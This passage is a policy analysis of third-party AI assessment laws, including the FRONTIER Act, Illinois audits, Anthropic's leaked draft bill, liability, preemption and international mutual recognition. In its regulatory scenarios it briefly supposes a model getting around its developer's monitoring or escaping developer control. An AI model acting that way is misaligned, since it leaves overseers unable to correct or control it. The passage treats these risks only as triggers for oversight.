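| Question | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Assessor's licence | None | From the Under Secretary |
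| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit follows the Illinois text almost word for word, but the two laws would cover different companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need an audit only under the federal bill, while a company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need one only in Illinois.

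To pass the IVO's assessment, a developer must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. If the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. If it puts the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and the model fails. No test can currently measure such a probability accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree. The definition would also allow a more useful model to pose more danger.

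To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, if the IVO departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. IVOs would have a good reason to report problems in writing, because in the last case an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

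The developer would still choose its IVO. For compliance audits, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result, but for IVOs it leaves the rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Those repeats, however, were random and frequent, and auditors' pay came to depend on them. If the Under Secretary rarely used this power, it would have little effect on how carefully IVOs worked.

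The bill deals with the shortage of assessors better than Illinois does. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one that had room for a client. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. But a single small IVO would be enough to start that year for every very large developer. With only two or three IVOs in business, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence.

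### From a bad finding to a stop order

If an IVO discovered that a model used only inside a company could get around the company's monitoring, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not hold the report back. The company would have 14 days to send the IVO a plan to fix the problem, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on the plan. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company would have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

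If new information meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would also have to report this within seven days. This partly addresses the problem that audit conclusions about AI can become misleading within weeks.

If the IVO thought the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. Except on constitutional grounds, the company couldn't challenge the order in court until it became final. Anyone who violated an order could face a penalty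 of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are strong powers for one official, who might be wrong or act for political reasons. The time limits and later court review reduce that risk. The Secretary could act without an IVO's written finding, but a finding would help justify an order and make a danger harder to ignore.

### Who pays if the verifier is wrong

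Under the FRONTIER Act, only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of people who died, could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, and only if the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused the harm. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had acted consistently with its legal duties could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The bill gives no such protection to firms that only perform compliance audits.

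The sponsors presumably want immunity because a firm with a few dozen staff could never pay for a disaster that cost billions, and it might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Without protection, the most careful firms might decline the work.

But the immunity is much broader than it needs to be to protect firms from ruin. The French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable because it had failed to follow up warning signs about the breast implant maker PIP, which is carelessness rather than wilful misconduct. An equally careless IVO would owe victims nothing. The bill also sets no fines for IVOs, so the main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would let IVOs survive a mistake and still give them and their insurers a reason to avoid one.

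The immunity does not cover the developer, whom victims could still sue under ordinary law. In this respect the FRONTIER Act is better for victims than the early version of California's SB 813, under which passing an assessment would have helped protect the developer.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June.

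Independent evaluators would assess developers and their models periodically. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A federal judge would decide whether to halt the model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

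Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the amount of harm is not the main difference. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent other federal officials, including the president, from stopping a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's own procedure.

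The criticism is much stronger on who acts first. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model immediately and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first, when people might already be using the model. A judge is a better safeguard against political misuse, but in an emergency the delay could matter more. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would also face less scrutiny than licensed IVOs, because registration identifies them to officials without testing their competence.

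Anthropic had a commercial interest in the details of the bill it was drafting because the law would apply to it. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 | Leaked in October 2026; under revision |
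| Who licenses assessors | Nobody | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (IVOs only) | Nobody; evaluators register with the Commerce Department |
| How often | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly audit; IVO report at least every six months | Periodically |
| Assessor's protection from lawsuits | None | Immune from claims for losses | IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury | None reported |
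| Power to stop a model | None | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Federal judge |
| Effect on other laws | Bars local rules on frontier models | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Overrides state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides some state laws on disclosure and incident reports |

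### What would happen to the state laws

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audit might never take place. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers, which include third-party auditing. "New" could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states create after the bill becomes law. Under the second reading, Illinois could keep its audit, so developers and the state would probably end up in court.

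The sponsors argue that people in every state deserve the same protection. Their June FAQ describes the plan as making the leading state laws national, with state attorneys general sharing the enforcement. The FRONTIER Act keeps state enforcement, so a state could still sue a developer that skipped its audit if the federal government did nothing. A developer that went a year without a required audit could be fined up to $365 million under the federal bill, at $1 million a day, but no more than $1 million in Illinois for a first violation.

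The July bill would stop states from going further, but it would override only state rules concerned with catastrophic risks. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development in general, including a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the July bill. However, the June override would have ended after three years, which the sponsors said in their FAQ would force Congress to stay engaged. The July override is permanent unless Congress repeals it, so if the federal audits turned out to be weak, states could not replace them with better ones.

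The Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as having equivalent or stricter rules, including on audits. Companies would then avoid a second audit, and the state would keep its power to require one.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave out

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports outside assessment but warns that badly designed schemes can be useless. In its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors write that such schemes could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's hiring law as apparently too narrow to change much. These warnings are useful for judging the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal proposal.

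The bill covers the sources of catastrophic risk fairly well. IVOs would have to examine models that a company uses only internally. Transluce will see such models at OpenAI but can't publish results about them. IVOs could demand access to records, staff and systems as well as the model, and would have to disclose any serious limits on their access.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a weakness because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back within the law's scope. A threshold based partly on what a model can do would avoid this, although somebody would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

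The bill does not cover most of the harms that people are likely to encounter. A hiring model that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk, because it would not kill or injure anyone or destroy property. The omission is deliberate, and the bill leaves states free to regulate how employers use AI. New York City could therefore keep its bias audits. But an IVO's favourable report would not cover bias, and a developer could easily advertise it to employers as if it did.

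Even within its own scope, the bill calls for assessments that nobody yet knows how to do well. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and experts disagree about the main risks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write minimum requirements for assessments. That is enough time to settle what records an IVO must see and how it must report, but probably too little to settle how it should estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so the first IVOs would have to work that out themselves.

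## What regulators must agree on for one assessment to count in several places

Few companies that sell AI in several countries can satisfy one authority by complying with another's rules, although Illinois may let its developers do so. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one authority accepts assessments or accreditations made under another's system. These agreements are well established for goods such as telecoms equipment but barely exist for AI.

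### One hiring tool in four cities

Suppose a vendor wants to sell the same CV-screening tool to employers in New York, Paris, London and Singapore in 2028. The New York employers will give the tool's score more weight than any other criterion, so the city's bias audit law will apply.

| | Assessment of the tool | Who may perform it | Whether an assessment from elsewhere counts |
|---|---|---|---|
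| New York | Bias audit within the past year, with a published summary | Any auditor independent of the employer and the vendor | Yes, if it contains the ratios New York requires |
| Paris | Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | The vendor itself | Only as evidence in the vendor's technical file |
| London | No compulsory audit; equality and data protection law apply | Anyone the vendor or customer chooses | No fixed rule; customers, regulators and courts decide |
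| Singapore | Voluntary testing | Anyone, including testers the AI Verify Foundation has accredited | No fixed rule; customers decide |

Employers in Paris and London will usually also need a data protection impact assessment, which describes how the tool uses personal data and what could go wrong for applicants. EU law requires it, and Britain kept that law, with changes, when it left the EU. An employer can therefore reuse much of a Paris assessment in London, which is the closest that any of the four cities come to sharing a single assessment.

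None of the four cities bars foreign assessors. A London firm may perform the New York audit, for example. But the vendor must provide different information in each place. New York requires selection rates by sex and race, while the EU requires evidence on topics ranging from training data to cyber security. Formal mutual recognition would save the vendor little, because the EU does not require an outside assessment of hiring tools, so there is none for a foreign certificate to replace. The vendor would save much more if the authorities accepted the same underlying evidence.

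### What the vendor can reuse

| Evidence | Use in all four cities | What the vendor must produce again |
|---|---|---|
| System description, training data records, release log | Yes, for the same version | Updates, and the EU's format for the technical file |
| Management procedures, ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, as supporting evidence | Procedures specific to the AI Act, such as incident reporting |
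| Security tests | Mostly | Tests of any local features or connections |
| Accuracy tests | The method | Results for French CVs and local jobs |
| Bias tests | Parts of the method | Results for local applicants and groups |
| Legal documents | No | New York's summary and notices; the EU declaration of conformity |

Published comparisons of standards can help the vendor find overlaps. The US standards agency NIST has published one that matches its voluntary framework for managing AI risks with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs the framework's recommendation on regular monitoring and review with the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, so the vendor could use the minutes of one yearly review for both. But a match only means that the two texts cover the same subject, so the vendor still has to check that the minutes contain everything each one requires.

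Bias results are the hardest evidence to reuse. New York's audit uses racial categories from US federal reporting, which put people of Chinese, Malay and Indian origin in a single group, "Asian". Singapore's official statistics count them separately. Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 400 Singaporean applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
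| Chinese | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Malay | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Indian | 40 | 20 | 50% | 1.00 |
| All three, as "Asian" | 400 | 188 | 47% | No other group to compare |

An auditor who used New York's categories would miss the low rate for Malay applicants. In Paris, the auditor would usually have no data on applicants' race, because French employers generally don't record it. Tests with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name would work in all four cities, but the vendor would need new names for each, since a name that suggests an ethnic group in Singapore may not do so in Paris.

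### Several regulators in one country

In London alone, the vendor and its customers may have to satisfy more than one regulator. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the British regulators for data protection, communications, competition and financial services. They share technical knowledge, but each keeps its own powers to investigate companies. The DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), based on interviews with companies that sell AI assurance, calls this market an important part of the wider system but does not promise that a report one regulator accepts would satisfy another. It also stresses that its findings are not policy.

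If a London bank used the screening tool, the data protection regulator would ask whether it collects more information than it needs and whether applicants can challenge a decision. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law and doesn't belong to the forum, might ask whether the tool puts disabled applicants at an unjustified disadvantage. Neither regulator could answer its questions from a New York bias audit. One well-organised technical file could help both, but only if they told vendors in advance what to include.

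The assurance companies told the DRCF that there was no agreement on which services count as AI assurance. Several were prioritising foreign rules such as the AI Act. They said they needed to do more work before offering assurance for British rules on online safety or digital markets. British assessors may therefore learn to check compliance with EU rules before British ones.

### What the authorities would have to settle

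Authorities that rely on one another's assessors must agree on who is fit to do the work. Many of the companies the DRCF interviewed offer to fix the weaknesses they find, and the larger ones actively help to do so. If a London firm helped to redesign the vendor's scoring, New York could reject the firm's bias audit under the city's independence rules, though a British customer might not object.

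The authorities must also decide what legal effect a foreign certificate has. It could count only as evidence, as a good report does in London and Singapore, or create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does in the EU. If the French authorities treated a Singapore test report as evidence, a careless report would do limited harm, because they could still question the vendor. If the report created a presumption, they would have to prove the tester wrong. Regulators would be sensible to start by treating one another's reports as evidence and to consider stronger legal effects after comparing some results.

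To read the full reports, regulators need access to confidential material that New York's published summaries and Singapore's pilot report leave out. The DRCF's interviewees have dealt with clients reluctant to give access by placing staff in the clients' teams, testing remotely, or having customers write access into purchase contracts. Regulators could use contracts too, accepting a foreign assessment only if the vendor had agreed to let them read the full report and they were obliged to keep it confidential.

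Regulators also need to learn about failures found in other countries. Suppose a London employer discovers that an update to its hiring tool has lowered the scores of people with career breaks, many of them mothers. The New York audit could remain valid for months, and the employer has no general duty to warn anyone there or in Singapore. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they withdraw, but a hiring tool has no such certificate. The vendor would have to correct the version it sells in France if that version broke the Act, but the French authorities might learn of the problem only if the vendor told them.

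Finally, regulators must agree on who can stop a bad assessor. In the breast implant scandal, German and French courts reached different conclusions about the same certifier. An agreement on AI should name the authority that investigates complaints about an assessor, and require other authorities to stop accepting the assessor's work if it loses its approval.

Each authority could also repeat a random sample of foreign tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If an assessor had falsified a fifth of the 200 reports it produced in a year, a random sample of ten would have about an 89% chance of including at least one false report (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

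### How accreditation crosses borders

Accreditation bodies already have a system for checking one another. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran it for laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it for certifiers. Their successor, Global ACI, took over both roles in January 2026, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026).

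Experts from other accreditation bodies examine a body such as UKAS against the international standard for its work, ISO/IEC 17011. If it passes, the other members accept results from the assessors it accredits.

The system doesn't yet go that far for AI. IAF (2025) distinguished two degrees of recognition. Certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same general rules, and "equivalent" if the certified companies also meet the same standard. In July 2025, 77 accreditation bodies had the first degree of recognition for management systems and 52 had the second for information security, but the list had no entry for AI.

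The Asia-Pacific part of the system has moved faster. By September 2025, APAC (2025), the regional group's list of endorsed standards, included both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. But each accreditation body must still gain its own recognition for each new subject. The American body ANAB belongs to the Asia-Pacific arrangement and accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, yet its *International Recognition*, which already reflects the 2026 merger, lists information security and anti-bribery among its recognised subjects but not AI. A customer in Paris therefore has good reason to trust ANAB's supervision of certifiers in general, but less reason to trust its AI programme.

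Full recognition can take years. ISO published its anti-bribery standard in 2016, but the American, British, French and Singaporean accreditation bodies only gained recognition for it in the year to October 2025, according to IAF's *GA Resolutions*. Recognition for AI certificates will probably come sooner, because demand is greater and the Asia-Pacific group has already acted. BSI holds three national accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. These are good advertising, but they also suggest that BSI doesn't expect one accreditation to satisfy customers everywhere.

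Global ACI wants regulators to write its arrangement into their rules. NATA's *Specifying the use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators published by the Australian accreditation body, contains a model clause that would require certificates and test results to come from bodies accredited by a member of the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". To use this clause for bias audits, New York would first need a standard for bias audits that accreditation bodies could use. Without one, the city would either have no qualified auditors or have to accept ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which contain no bias results.

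Such standards may be coming. *AI Conformity Assessment*, safeaipro's summary of a webinar for standards experts, reports that an ISO working group has a target of May 2027 for publishing schemes to certify AI products.

The new organisation could also help customers spot certificates that are no longer valid. In Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), members agreed in principle to take over CertSearch, a database of accredited management system certificates. The vendor's customers could look up its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate there if the certifier had entered it, but they would not find New York audits or Singapore test reports.

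### Trade agreements, the WTO and Article 39

Governments also accept foreign assessors through trade agreements. Under a typical EU mutual recognition agreement, laboratories on each side test products against the other side's law, so exporters can use an assessor at home but must still meet the rules of the market they sell to. These agreements apply only to listed types of product, and the EU's older ones do not list AI systems.

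Article 39 of the AI Act would extend this approach to AI. It allows assessors from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard. According to the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements, but it appears to have concluded none for AI so far.

A Singapore laboratory therefore can't certify face-recognition software for the EU, however good its work is. It could set up a company in an EU country and apply for designation there. British assessors had to do this for other products after Brexit ended their status as notified bodies. BSI certifies medical devices for the EU through a Dutch company. Article 39 doesn't affect the hiring tool, which needs no outside assessor.

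The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade applies to many more countries but requires less of them. Members must accept one another's assessment results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the assessments are as reliable as their own. Each member judges reliability for itself, so the duty is easy to avoid. According to safeaipro, a WTO committee adopted guidelines in 2024 to help regulators design assessments that don't create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The guidelines cover assessment in general. The agreement covers products rather than services, and it is debatable which a hiring tool is if employers rent it over the internet.

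| Machinery | What it recognises | Whether it covers AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global ACI's arrangement | Accreditations by member bodies | Partly: general rules for certifiers apply, and the Asia-Pacific arrangement includes ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The EU's older mutual recognition agreements | Assessors in partner countries, for listed products | They list no AI systems |
| Article 39 of the AI Act | Assessors from outside the EU as notified bodies | Yes, but only once the EU has an agreement with their country |
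| WTO agreement and 2024 guidelines | Results that a member considers equivalent | Probably AI in goods; unclear for online services |

### The AIQI Consortium and the Paris Call

Assessors and accreditation bodies have started to develop common methods without waiting for governments. UKAS and the TIC Council, the testing industry's trade association, set up the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium (AIQI) to carry out the Walbrook Accord, a declaration from a London summit in May 2024. The consortium has participants from more than 25 countries, and the IAF joined shortly before it merged into Global ACI (IAF, 2025).

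Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wants mutual recognition of AI certificates and warns that companies otherwise face "a patchwork of incompatible national frameworks". The consortium promotes ISO/IEC 42001, but another of its projects is more promising for products like the screening tool. *Current AIQI Work Programs* describes this project as a framework of concrete requirements for AI products that takes account of laws in different regions. The consortium's members sell or accredit assessments, so they would gain from their wider use. They cannot make New York or France accept a result, but regulators would find it easier to adopt a common method that assessors already used.

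Governments have concentrated on the most capable models. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The Dutch government's published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

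The signatories of Macron's Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so two governments could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its promise. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further, calling for compulsory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

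The alerts are the part of the Paris Call most likely to help regulators in other countries. If the language model behind the screening tool began to leak applicants' CVs, one signatory could warn the others before employers in their countries noticed. But France was the only one of the vendor's four markets whose government was among the first signatories. Others can still sign.

### Common rules or variety

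Common rules would make assessment cheaper. Suppose that in each of four cities the vendor pays $30,000 for evidence that could be the same everywhere, such as system records and security tests, and $10,000 for local bias tests and legal documents. Four separate assessments would cost $160,000. If all four cities accepted the same system records and security tests, the vendor would pay for them once, and the total would fall to $70,000.

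The saving could also attract vendors that would otherwise stay away. A vendor that expected to earn $25,000 a year in Singapore would not pay $40,000 a year to sell there, but it might pay $10,000. Employers there would then have more tools to choose from, and assessors would have more customers.

The countries with the largest markets would probably write the common rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a paper for Canada's national standards body, observes that these countries have considerable influence over standards and that smaller countries must take account of their requirements. A common bias audit based on American racial categories would be cheap for the vendor but nearly useless to Malay applicants in Singapore. Some local differences also reflect political choices that an accreditation agreement should not override, such as France's reluctance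 to record race.

Using different tests can also protect against a shared mistake. Suppose a common test has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If all four cities rely on it, there is a 20% chance that they all approve the faulty tool. If each city uses a different test that is equally likely to miss the fault, and the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16% (0.2⁴). In practice the tests would probably share some blind spots, so the real figure would be higher.

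This protection depends on the cities sharing their findings. If they don't, the faulty tool will still pass in an average of 0.8 of the four cities, the same as with the common test. If one city's discovery leads all of them to stop using the tool, it stays in use only if all four tests miss the fault. Countries that keep their results secret therefore pay for separate tests but gain little safety from the variety.

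Secrecy also limits what regulators can learn from experiments. New York's law has many weaknesses, but researchers could identify them because employers had to publish their audits. If every country had adopted New York's method in 2023, they would all have copied its problems with missing data and pooled records. Singapore's pilot taught testers a lot about method, but without the scores, other countries can't compare how well the approaches worked. A permanent federal override of state audit laws would also leave American regulators with fewer experiments to learn from.

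For hiring tools, a common core with local additions would probably work best. All four cities could accept the same system records, security tests and rules on assessors' independence, while each chose its own groups and measures of fairness. In line with this approach, some of the DRCF's interviewees thought that standards for particular uses would matter more than broad AI frameworks. A shared standard for bias audits could specify how to handle missing data and record each test without specifying which groups to compare.

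Regulators could start by sharing alerts about serious faults and withdrawn certificates. They would need to agree on what to report and how to protect confidential details, but not on what counts as fair, and each could still make its own decisions.
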